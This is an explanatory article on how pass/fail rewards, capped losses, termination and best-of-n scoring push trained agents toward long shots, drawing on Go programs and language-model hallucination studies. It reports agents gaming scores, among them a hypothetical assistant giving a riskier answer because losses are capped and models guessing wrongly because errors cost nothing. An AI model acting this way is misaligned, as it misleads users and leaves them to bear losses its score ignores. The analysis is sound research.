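# How pass/fail rewards and capped losses lead trained AI agents to take long shots

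## How a reward rule can make risk pay

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting and receives a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that actions that brought a high reward become more likely. Developers have used this method to train programs that play board games, walking robots, and language models that write software. Training runs through many episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to the point where reward is no longer counted.

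The outcome is what actually happened, measured in full, and the reward is the number the developer's scoring rule assigns to it. For an agent that trades with a client's money for a month, the outcome is the client's gain or loss in dollars. The developer could use that figure as the reward, which would make it a graded reward, one that rises and falls with the quality of the outcome. The developer could also give 1 for any month that ends in profit and 0 for any other, stop counting losses once they reach the client's deposit, end the episode when the account is empty, or run ten attempts and score only the best. These alternatives are convenient, but each leaves out part of the outcome.

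Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) calls this rule risk-neutral, in contrast to risk-averse policies, which accept a lower average for more certainty, and risk-seeking ones, which prefer a less certain but possibly high reward. An agent trained in the standard way should therefore have no preference for risk in its reward, but the same is true of outcomes only if reward rises in a straight line with the outcome.

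Suppose an agent can choose between an action that leaves the client exactly even and a gamble that wins or loses a dollar with equal chance. In dollars, the two are worth the same on average. But if the scoring gives one point per dollar gained and counts every loss as zero, the gamble scores half a point on average and the safe action scores nothing. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the gamble. Although it has no taste for risk, it is variance-seeking in outcomes, meaning that it prefers the more spread-out of two distributions because the reward rule rewards the spread.

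Economists use curves like this to describe a person's attitude to risk. Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, do the same, with a curve that bends upwards for a risk-seeker and downwards for someone cautious. Here the bend comes from the scoring rule instead. For much the same reason, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, call their agents' objective "ostensibly" risk-neutral. Nobody gave those agents a preference for risk, but under some conditions their best available policy is the risky one.

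If the outcome follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average m and spread, or standard deviation, s, we can calculate exactly when a rule favours risk and how strongly. The calculation uses two standard functions. Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of that distribution's curve at z. Under a graded reward, the expected reward is m, whatever the value of s.

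### Pass or fail

With a reward of 1 or 0, expected reward is the same thing as the probability of success, and standard reinforcement learning maximises that probability, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Put the pass mark at an outcome of 0. The average outcome then lies m/s spreads above the mark, and the chance of passing is

Φ(m/s).

Under a pass/fail reward, more spread helps only an agent that expects to fall short. With m = −1, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 raises the agent's chance of passing from 16% to 31%. If the agent expects to clear the mark, with m = +1, the same doubling lowers its chance from 84% to 69%. At m = 0, the chance is 50% whatever the spread.

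When its options average below the pass mark, such an agent will also accept a lower average in exchange for a wider spread. An action with an average of −2 and a spread of 3 passes about 25% of the time, against 16% for one with an average of −1 and a spread of 1, so it earns more reward even though it is one unit worse for the client on average. This is a long shot, meaning an action with a small chance of a good result and a large chance of a bad one that is worse on average than an available alternative. When the options average above the pass mark, the agent is too cautious instead. It scores better with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25 than with an average of 1 and a spread of 1, because it then passes 98% of the time.

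Kane and Simmons give an example of the same pattern in sport, where a losing hockey team takes off its goalkeeper to add an attacker. This raises the chance of an equaliser but also of losing by more goals, so a team that cared about its goal difference over the season might never do it. Kane and Simmons built a planner that estimates the full range of rewards each of several policies could bring, then switches during play to the one most likely to end above a given threshold. The planner picks more aggressive policies as the threshold moves towards the high end of what is achievable, and more cautious ones as it moves down. In a Super Mario simulator, one of their test settings, the risk-seeking policies tended to go after every coin or monster in reach, which could bring a higher score but left Mario exposed to being killed for longer.

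Taking long shots is reasonable if only winning matters. A hockey team that is trailing late in a knockout match is right to pull its goalkeeper, because losing by four goals is no worse than losing by one. Go programs rewarded only for winning are the familiar example in machine learning. Rewarding only wins does harm when the margin also affects someone.

### A floor under the losses

A reward floor is a lowest possible reward, below which worse outcomes cost the agent nothing more. Put the floor at 0. Outcomes above it count at face value and everything below counts as zero, so the expected reward is

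m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s).

People in finance have long known this formula. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, and a holder who would lose by buying doesn't buy, so the payoff never drops below zero. *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model* (Choi, Kwak and colleagues, 2021) gives the option's price for any asset whose final price is normally distributed. When the fixed price is zero, its formula is the one above.

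As s grows, the formula's value changes at a rate of φ(m/s), which is always positive. More spread therefore raises the expected reward at every m, whether the agent expects to do well or badly. Option traders rely on the same fact, and *The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market* (2025) uses it in a proof, stating that the option's price is strictly increasing in volatility. The effect is largest when the average outcome is at the floor. When the average is three spreads above the floor, φ(m/s) is about 0.004, so the agent has almost nothing to gain from gambling.

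Nearer the floor, the two rules can rank the same pair of actions in opposite order. Suppose a sound action has average 1 and spread 1, and a wild one has average 0 and spread 3. Under pass/fail scoring, the sound action ranks higher because it passes 84% of the time, compared with 50% for the wild one. With a floor, the wild action ranks higher because its average reward is 1.20, compared with 1.08 for the sound one.

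People have limited liability when they keep the gains from a risk but bear its losses only up to a limit. The standard example is a firm in debt. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $100 million and can choose between two projects. The safe one would leave it with $110 million. The risky one has a 40% chance of leaving it with $200 million and a 60% chance of leaving it with $20 million, for an average of $92 million. After repaying the lenders, the owners would keep $10 million from the safe project and an average of $40 million from the risky one. They therefore prefer the risky project, even though it is worth $18 million less on average, because the lenders' average repayment falls from $100 million to $52 million. Hou (2022), in *Gambling for redemption or ripoff?*, describes this as asset substitution, in which shareholders may accept a project that loses money on average because they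 keep the upside while bondholders bear the downside. An agent with a reward floor is in the owners' position, because losses below the floor don't reduce its reward and fall on someone else.

### When a failure ends the episode

Termination is the ending of an episode by an event such as a fall or a bankruptcy, after which neither gains nor losses count. It works like a floor in one respect: an agent that holds b and loses more than b is charged only b. But the agent also loses its continuation value, the reward it could still have expected had the episode gone on. Call that V, and treat it as a fixed amount for simplicity. The expected total is then

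−b + (m + b) Φ((m + b)/s) + s φ((m + b)/s) + V Φ((m + b)/s).

Everything before the last term is the floor formula, measured from the point of ruin. The last term is a pass/fail reward of size V for avoiding ruin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues split a policy's value in the same way, into parts they label limited liability, which encourages risk, and survival, which discourages it.

Which part is larger depends on how much future the agent has to lose. In this simplified version, a little more spread helps whenever V(m + b) is less than s². An agent that expects to be ruined has m + b below zero, so it always gains from spread. Gambling is the option that loses it the least and gives it the best chance of survival. An agent that expects to survive gambles only if V is small.

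Hou's story about the early days of Federal Express fits the first situation. The company had $5,000 in its account and a $24,000 fuel bill due on Monday. Its founder, Fred Smith, flew to Las Vegas and turned the $5,000 into $32,000 by gambling. When asked how he could do it, he said that the planes could not have flown without the fuel money anyway. Hou considers the gamble good for nearly everyone, including creditors, because it was just large enough to keep a viable business alive. But when carrying on is worth less to the owners than the debt they would have to repay, they do best by making a very large bet that fails as often as possible, at the creditors' expense.

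### The best of several attempts

A developer may let the agent try a task n times and count only the best result. If the attempts are independent, the expected value of the best one is m plus s times a factor that depends only on n. The factor is about 1.54 for ten attempts, according to a University of Washington table, and about 2.51 for a hundred. The second figure follows from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026), which gives the average distance between the lowest and highest of 100 draws as 5.015 spreads. The expected maximum is half of that by symmetry, as Cook notes elsewhere.

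More spread helps here at every m, as it does with a floor, but the benefit does not shrink when the agent is already doing well. One extra unit of spread raises the expected score as much as 1.54 extra units of average with ten attempts, and as much as 2.51 with a hundred. An action with one more unit of spread but an average two units lower can therefore score worse under best-of-10 and better under best-of-100.

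Whether that is bad depends on what happens to the other attempts. If they cost nothing and the best one is easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof that a checker can verify, wide-ranging attempts are what the developer ought to want. It goes wrong if the user will get only one attempt, or if the discarded ones do damage along the way. It also goes wrong if the scores are noisy, since the top score then belongs partly to the luckiest candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works this out for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the best-measured one. Only the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences carries over into real improvement. If half of the variation is noise, then a winner among ten that appears to lead the average by 1.54 spreads is really ahead by 0.77. (When each attempt can only pass or fail,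 the best-of-n score becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

The table gives the expected reward under each rule for the same four distributions. The termination row uses outcomes measured from the point of ruin and an assumed continuation value of 3, and it omits the constant −b.

| Reward rule | m = −1, s = 1 | m = −1, s = 2 | m = +1, s = 1 | m = +1, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
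| Graded | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pass/fail at 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Floor at 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Termination at 0 | 0.56 | 1.32 | 3.61 | 3.47 |
| Best of 10 | 0.54 | 2.08 | 2.54 | 4.08 |

Real risks are often not symmetrical like a bell curve, so these rules can also favour an action that looks unlike a long shot because it nearly always works, but that occasionally ends in disaster. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant has one answer left to give and the user's accumulated satisfaction stands at 10 points. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20. An extreme answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses 100. If losses count in full, the moderate answer gains 7 points on average and the extreme one gains 4.5. But the user leaves once satisfaction reaches zero, so the assistant can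 lose at most 10 points. With losses capped at 10, the moderate answer gains 8 points on average and the extreme one gains 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

### Three things called variance

Reinforcement learning researchers use "variance" for several quantities, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. The formulas above concern the spread of outcomes under one policy, meaning how much the results vary when the same trained agent attempts the same task many times.

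Randomness in an agent's actions is different from variation in its outcomes. Many policies are partly random by design; a language model, for instance, usually draws each word from a set of likely ones. This can widen the spread of outcomes, but it need not. An agent that flips a coin to choose between two equally safe roads still arrives every time. Results can also vary widely when the actions are predictable, as when an agent always bets its whole account on one horse.

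Results also vary between training runs. A developer who trains the same program twice from different random starting points will usually get two different policies. Each could produce steady results even if the gap between them is large. Keeping the best of ten runs takes advantage of this gap, while taking the best of ten attempts by one agent takes advantage of variation within a single policy. Pass/fail scoring, floors and termination apply to each episode separately, so their effect depends on the spread of outcomes, whatever its source.

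### Incentive and disposition

The results so far are about incentives. They show which action scores highest under a given rule, and anyone can check them by hand, but they do not show what a trained agent will do. A disposition is a tendency that training has actually produced in a policy, and we can find one only by observing how the agent behaves.

The risks a trained agent takes can differ from those its reward rule favors. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that were rewarded when the agent tried them, so a long shot that succeeds once in ten thousand episodes may never succeed during training, and the agent never learns to take it, even if its expected reward is high. An agent that learned to gamble under conditions that rewarded it may also keep gambling when those conditions no longer hold, such as when it is comfortably ahead.

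An agent's risky behavior does not necessarily show that its reward favors risk, as a grid-world experiment in *Beyond Expectations* (2024) illustrates. The agent has to reach a goal near a cliff, and some of its moves go in a random direction. It can take a short route close to the edge or a safer detour. Reaching the goal earns +1, falling earns −1, and either one ends the episode. The experimenters tuned the setting until both strategies had similar expected returns, and the two trained policies they compared came out at 0.484 and 0.479. The reward therefore gave the agent hardly any reason to prefer one route. Yet REINFORCE, a standard training method, produced a policy that fell more often than the one from the experimenters' own risk-averse method.

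Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume perfectly rational agents that know the odds, and they say their model leaves out the details of learning. Their theorems are good evidence that a reward rule can create an incentive to take risks, but taken alone they are no evidence that trained agents learn to act on it. Stronger evidence of such learning would come from training agents that differ only in the reward rule and finding that the one with the suspect rule takes more risks. Each case therefore requires judging separately whether the rule scores the risky action higher and whether agents trained under it have learned to take that action.

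## Go programs rewarded only for winning

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround by the end. The second player also receives a fixed bonus called the komi, usually 7.5 points, to make up for moving second. The player with more points wins. Although every finished game has an exact margin, the developers of most strong Go programs have rewarded only the win, so a victory by half a point earns the same reward as a victory by fifty. Go is an unusually clear case of pass/fail reward because the developers had a full score and chose not to use it.

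### Giving points away when ahead

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players ever, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Its objective is to win, regardless of the margin in points. Silver (2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on the final results of games the program played against itself, and trained a second network to predict the winner from a given position. During a game, a tree search uses both networks to explore possible sequences of moves and estimate the chance of winning at the positions it reaches, then favours the move with the best prospects.

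One of AlphaGo's creators said that the program would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. If each plan, when it fails, loses by as much as it would have won by, the 99% plan is worth about 1.5 points on average and the 80% plan is worth 12, so a program rewarded in points would choose the 80% plan. AlphaGo's more cautious choice is what the threshold formula predicts for an agent above the pass mark.

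Move 167 of the second game looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance. An Younggil, a professional player, suggested reading such slack moves as "a declaration of victory".

Some slack play comes from indifference to points rather than caution. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), a paper about a program of the same name for the small 9×9 board, points out that an estimated chance of winning close to 0 or 1 hardly distinguishes good moves from bad ones. If every sensible move wins 99.9% of the time, the program may pick one that gives up six points without making the win any safer, because keeping them wouldn't increase its reward.

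A match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, shows how far a winning margin can understate a program's ability. SAI, set to maximise its chance of winning, won the first game by only 2.5 points. The organisers then added two points of handicap after each win, and SAI won again with handicaps of two and four points. It lost with six, then changed colours and won with six. The first game was probably closer than it had to be, because SAI gained nothing from a larger margin.

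*SAI* reports a more controlled comparison between Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor and rewarded only for wins, and a version of SAI that aimed for a high score. Each played 200 games against the same weaker network. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 won games from each program without knowing which program had played them. In those games, Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. The gap is consistent with the expected effect of the reward, but other differences between the programs may also have contributed to it.

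### The bad moves of game four

An agent that expects to lose should instead gamble. The fourth game against Lee looks at first like an example. AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board. 9to5Google quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 but did not detect it until around move 87. The program estimated its chance of winning at 70% at move 79. That estimate collapsed at move 87, and the program played a run of very bad moves from there to move 101. It resigned at move 180.

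If those moves were gambles, solid play would have lost slowly and almost surely, so the program tried anything that might still win, since losing by more points didn't reduce its reward. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, instead blamed a known weakness of tree search for the play around moves 79 to 87. A tree search can't examine everything, so it prunes lines that look unimportant, and sometimes a pruned line decides the game. Ormerod thought the moves from 87 to 101 were typical of the mistakes that programs of this kind make.

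Pruning explains how AlphaGo got into trouble better than it explains the moves AlphaGo played after its estimated chance of winning had fallen. A related flaw in the search could also account for those later moves. The search values a move by averaging over the continuations it has examined. A crude threat that wins if the opponent ignores it and loses points if the opponent answers will therefore look better than it is while the average still includes many lines in which the opponent doesn't answer. A program that is ahead has better moves to play, but one that is behind may rank the threat highest. Playing it would look like gambling on a blunder that a player like Lee would never make.

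The evidence suggests that AlphaGo's bad moves were errors rather than sensible gambles. Commentators put Lee in the lead only by move 92, and An named AlphaGo's move 105 as the one that finally lost the game. AlphaGo therefore probably still had a fair chance at move 87 if it played soundly, so desperate moves were a poor way to maximise its probability of winning. Lee was also short of time and soon had to make every move within a minute. *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, a mailing-list post from the time, argues that a top human in AlphaGo's place would have complicated the position and set Lee difficult problems to solve in that minute. That would have been a sensible gamble, but AlphaGo's run of plainly bad moves does not look like an attempt at it.

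Lee's own move 78 may have been the closest thing to a successful long shot in game four. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and became convinced that the move didn't work. It won because AlphaGo answered it wrongly. By then Lee had lost three games in a row, and commentators had begun to expect him to lose this one too.

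Someone with access to the program could find out whether the move was a good gamble or an error by playing out the position at move 87 against a strong opponent, several hundred times with AlphaGo's move and several hundred times with a solid alternative. A good gamble would win more often than the alternative but tend to lose by more when it failed, while an error would win less often. A longer search would be a second check, since the program should then drop an error but still choose a good gamble. Showing that the reward caused the gamble would also require a copy of the program trained on points, which should not choose it.

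One experiment in *SAI* comes close to the first of these tests. Three strong networks played a much weaker one under a severe handicap. The weak network started with two stones on the board, and the strong one got six bonus points in partial compensation. Two of the strong networks won less than 5% of these games. The experimenters then changed the evaluation so that the networks played as if they were less far behind, and those two won 12.0% and 22.5%. If they had already been choosing the gambles most likely to succeed, this change could not have made them win more. They were therefore misplaying bad positions, perhaps because moves are hard to rank when the chance of winning is near zero. However, the third network gained nothing, and results under milder handicaps were inconsistent.

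### A planner that gambles on purpose

The planner that Kane and Simmons built to finish above a required score gambles deliberately. Besides Super Mario, they tested it on a driver who has to deliver a pizza across a ten-by-ten grid. A safe step loses 6 points and moves the driver one square 80% of the time. A risky step loses only 2 points, but it moves the driver one square 9% of the time, two squares 7% of the time, and otherwise nowhere. On average, the driver loses 7.5 points per square with safe steps and about 8.7 with risky ones, but a lucky run of risky steps delivers the pizza with very few points lost.

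The planner switched between two policies, one that maximises average reward and one that favours risk. Kane and Simmons compared switching with always following the first policy, over 10,000 deliveries for each required total. With a required total of −100, switching cut failures from 3,120 to 2,166. With a harder requirement of −88.5, it cut them from 6,285 to 3,844.

Gambling also lost some deliveries that the ordinary policy would have won, 458 at the easier threshold and 830 at the harder one. The planner still gambles because doing so turns more losses into wins than wins into losses. Kane and Simmons also tried a planner that included the running total in its description of the situation. It took more risky steps as the total approached the threshold and went back to safe ones once the total passed it.

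The gain from switching depended on knowing the odds. In a simplified model of the Mario game, switching reduced failures by 18% at a threshold of 30. In the actual simulator, it reduced them by only 2% at the same threshold, from 838 to 821 in 1,000 worlds, and did not help at a threshold of 80. The results show that a threshold can make long shots worthwhile, sometimes by a wide margin. They do not show that training would lead agents to take them, because these planners calculated their policies from a model instead of learning them from reward.

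### Putting points back into the reward

Go programmers have long objected to the obvious fix, rewarding the score margin, because programs play worse that way. Before neural networks took over, Go programs judged a position by playing it out many times with partly random moves. Counting wins worked better than averaging scores, because a few unusually large wins could outweigh many narrow losses in the average.

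Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested the objection by training a version of Leela Zero, a modern Go program, to predict and maximise the score difference on the 9×9 board. It learned to play, but stopped improving about 1,500 Elo rating points below SAI, a gap at which the weaker side should win about one game in 5,600. A strong human amateur beat it 14–1. In balanced positions it repeatedly played for a bigger lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result.

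That is strong evidence against the simplest fix, at least in Go, but it doesn't show that playing for points always weakens a program so much. A program that maximised its average margin well would not keep losing games by overreaching, since losing also lowers its margin, so some of the weakness must come from poor learning. SAI also differed from the score-trained program in its inputs and in how it generated practice games.

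In Carcassonne, a tile-laying game, rewarding score difference worked better by contrast. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two tree-search players of the game, each with a budget of 400 simulations. The player rewarded by score difference beat the one rewarded for wins, draws and losses in 48 of 50 games when it moved second, and in 45 of 50 when it moved first. With so few simulations, each score probably gave the search much more information than a win or loss alone would have.

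Earlier Go programmers also knew that a program counting only wins could keep giving up points until it lost a game it had been winning. Their two remedies were to reserve about a tenth of the reward for the score margin and to adjust the komi whenever the program's chance of winning became too high or too low. KataGo and SAI use newer methods related to these.

#### KataGo's score term

KataGo is an open-source program that Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained mainly to make learning cheaper. If x is the final margin in points, its search maximises the expected value of

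sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is the usual reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin, but more slowly the further the margin is from x₀. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts, so this term is steepest around that margin. The width of the board is b, which is 19 on a full-sized board. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

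With c at 0.5, an extra point near x₀ is worth about as much as 0.8 of a percentage point in the chance of winning. That is enough to decide between moves that all win, but too little to change AlphaGo's choice in its creator's example. With x₀ at zero and the same assumption about losing margins, the 99% plan scores 1.00 and the 80% plan scores 0.75. KataGo would choose the 20-point win only if the chance of achieving it were above about 90%.

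KataGo's score term also removes only part of the incentive to gamble. Suppose the program is 10 points behind on a full-sized board, and solid play would lose by 10 points on average, with a spread of 10. A wild alternative would lose by 20 on average, with a spread of 30. It wins about 25% of the time instead of 16%, so a pure win reward favours it. The score term, centred on the 10-point deficit, takes away a little under half of that advantage. The program would still gamble here, but it would turn down worse gambles that a win-only program would accept.

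Wu doesn't report a training run without the score term, so the term's separate effect on strength is unknown. The paper does report that removing "auxiliary" targets for score and board ownership made training take about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Those targets are extra predictions that help the network learn where on the board a game was lost, but they don't change the program's goal. KataGo does show that some reward for points is compatible with great strength. It beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaGo's successor, in 239 of 400 games under equal search limits, after training with far less computation.

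#### SAI's moving pass mark

SAI still learns from wins and losses, but it learns how the chance of winning would change if the player had x extra points:

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the estimated lead on the board before komi, and β measures how certain that estimate is. Morandin and colleagues had the program restart some practice games midway with a different komi so that it could learn both numbers. During play, SAI can average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps. Each handicap sets a different pass mark, so the average is close to a graded reward within that range.

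The table shows the trade-off on the 9×9 board for one of the more ambitious settings, where handicaps bring the estimated chance of winning at least halfway to 50%. The figures are averages for three strong networks, and the margins count only games they won.

| When SAI plays for points | Wins as Black against itself | Wins as White against itself (margin) | Wins as White against a weak network (margin) |
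|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 69.2% (8.9) | 97.2% (7.5) |
| Always | under 1% | 50.8% (16.5) | 85.2% (28.9) |
| Only above a 50% chance of winning | 26.8% | 52.5% (22.2) | 90.7% (36.2) |
| Only above a 70% chance of winning | 28.7% | 60.0% (17.1) | 89.5% (30.8) |

The collapse in Black's results shows why the setting should depend on the position. Black starts slightly behind at this komi, and the altered evaluation treats the game as closer to even than it is, which leaves SAI with less incentive to catch up against an equal opponent. Most of the harm is avoided if SAI plays for points only when it is ahead. Against the weak network, a milder setting used only when SAI's estimated chance of winning was above 50% reduced White's wins only slightly, from 97.2% to 95.5%, and raised the average winning margin from 7.5 points to 23.5. These margins exclude lost games, so they overstate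 how much the average outcome improved.

This version fixes slack play but not long shots, because the agent goes back to playing only to win as soon as it falls behind. That may suit a tournament player, but someone who loses more when the defeat is larger would need the long shots fixed instead.

### When only winning matters

In an ordinary tournament game, the margin of victory doesn't matter. Lee was no worse off when AlphaGo played loosely, and DeepMind was no worse off for losing game four badly. Rewarding points can even make an agent less likely to win, particularly if the points don't measure the final result. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that, in the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent trained on the game's built-in score could neglect to attack the enemy base and miss its best chance to win. However, the same agent design also learned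 relatively poorly from a win/loss reward at a high difficulty level.

Even a player who cares only about winning may want a few spare points, because the estimated chance of winning can be wrong. A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* proposed taking the larger margin whenever doing so lowers that estimate only slightly, as a buffer against positions the program misjudges. AlphaGo's estimate of 70% just after Lee's move 78 shows how large such an error can be. People who study with a Go program value the points themselves, because they want to know the best move even in a position that is already won. A program that rates all winning moves equally can't show them that move. Wu cites this use and handicap games as the reasons for KataGo's score term.

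## Language models that guess because wrong answers cost nothing

Unlike a Go program, which loses the game if it stops playing, a language model facing a hard question can say that it doesn't know. Models often answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

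Some of a language model's errors originate before any training with rewards. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, can't be worked out from other examples. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but many remain. Kalai and colleagues look at how developers score answers to explain why.

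### Silence never scores higher

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues show that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving it scores more than zero on average.

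Language models have an incentive to guess when a wrong answer can't score lower than not answering. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 100 wouldn't remove that incentive. If a wrong answer scored lower than not answering, a model that was unsure enough would score better on average by not answering.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version for the journal *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini would rank higher if the penalty for each wrong answer were even a tenth of the points given for a correct one.

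Most of the tests that developers watch use the first kind of ranking. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include science and mathematics exams and SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass tests. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a guess may score higher than "I don't know".

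Benchmark scores affect guessing indirectly, through developers, who use them to choose data, training methods and the version they release. When developers use the same right-or-wrong rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, it changes the model directly. The benchmark survey is good evidence that the incentive is widespread, but it does not measure how much guessing the incentive causes.

There is less evidence on training. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models and found that the ones built for long step-by-step reasoning hallucinated more on three benchmarks. However, four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, so they were not trained directly with a pass/fail reward.

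Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by measuring one model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after pass/fail training. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other question sets. Accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, called calibration error, grew from 0.40 to 0.46. Pass/fail training therefore left an already overconfident model somewhat worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions. This finding concerns stated confidence, not how often the model guesses when it could decline.

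### Whether a guess is a gamble

Under this rule, a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one, so even the most cautious test-taker should guess. In Go, rewarding only the win favours risky moves when the program is behind and safe moves when it is ahead. A language model graded by this rule has a higher expected score if it answers than if it leaves a blank, however unsure it is. The rule does not favour wilder answers, because the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected score.

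A guess becomes a gamble when someone acts on it. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −L, then a guess with probability p of being correct is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. When this is negative, the user would have been better off with no answer.

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, its share of unanswered questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. If a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right one helps, each additional answer does net harm averaging about 0.8 times the benefit of a right answer. That makes these guesses long shots, since leaving the questions unanswered would have done no harm.

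A guess can be worth having when L, the user's loss from a wrong answer, is small. Someone trying to remember the title of a film can check a suggestion in seconds, and may prefer a 9% chance of the right title to no answer. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity limit of a lift. The objection to guessing therefore depends on the user bearing losses that the score leaves out. This is a case of limited liability, and it doesn't require a preference for more variable outcomes.

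Pass/fail scoring can also favour the riskier of two answers when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a lift's limit being 1,000 kg, 30% to 600 kg and 30% to 500 kg. Answering "1,000 kg" gives the highest expected score, but there is a 60% chance that the limit is lower and the answer could lead someone to overload the lift. Answering "500 kg" is more likely to be wrong but wouldn't create that danger.

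### What an error should cost

The repair is to give errors a score below zero. If a wrong answer scores −L and silence scores 0, answering pays only when p − (1 − p)L is positive, which means when p is above L/(1 + L). A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t).

For a confidence threshold of 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores zero on average. The penalty is 3 for a threshold of 0.75, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would score above zero on average whenever confidence exceeded two-thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.

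Developers can get the same incentive without negative scores by giving credit of t for "I don't know" and zero for errors. Both methods have a weakness in the lift example, because they score a dangerous error the same as a harmless one.

Examiners have long used such penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose that test designers state the penalty in each question, because the right value depends on the user. They want designers to build penalties into the benchmarks that developers already report, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

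Kalai and colleagues queried four leading models in February 2026 to illustrate the problem. They ran SimpleQA normally, then with a check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table gives approximate percentages, with error and abstention rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the check |
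|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removes between a third and two-thirds of the errors but also lowers every model's accuracy. A developer who cares about an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason to leave it out. If each error carried a penalty of about 0.55 or more, the check would raise all four models' scores. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, so these error rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, and later models may differ.

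### Telling a model what errors cost

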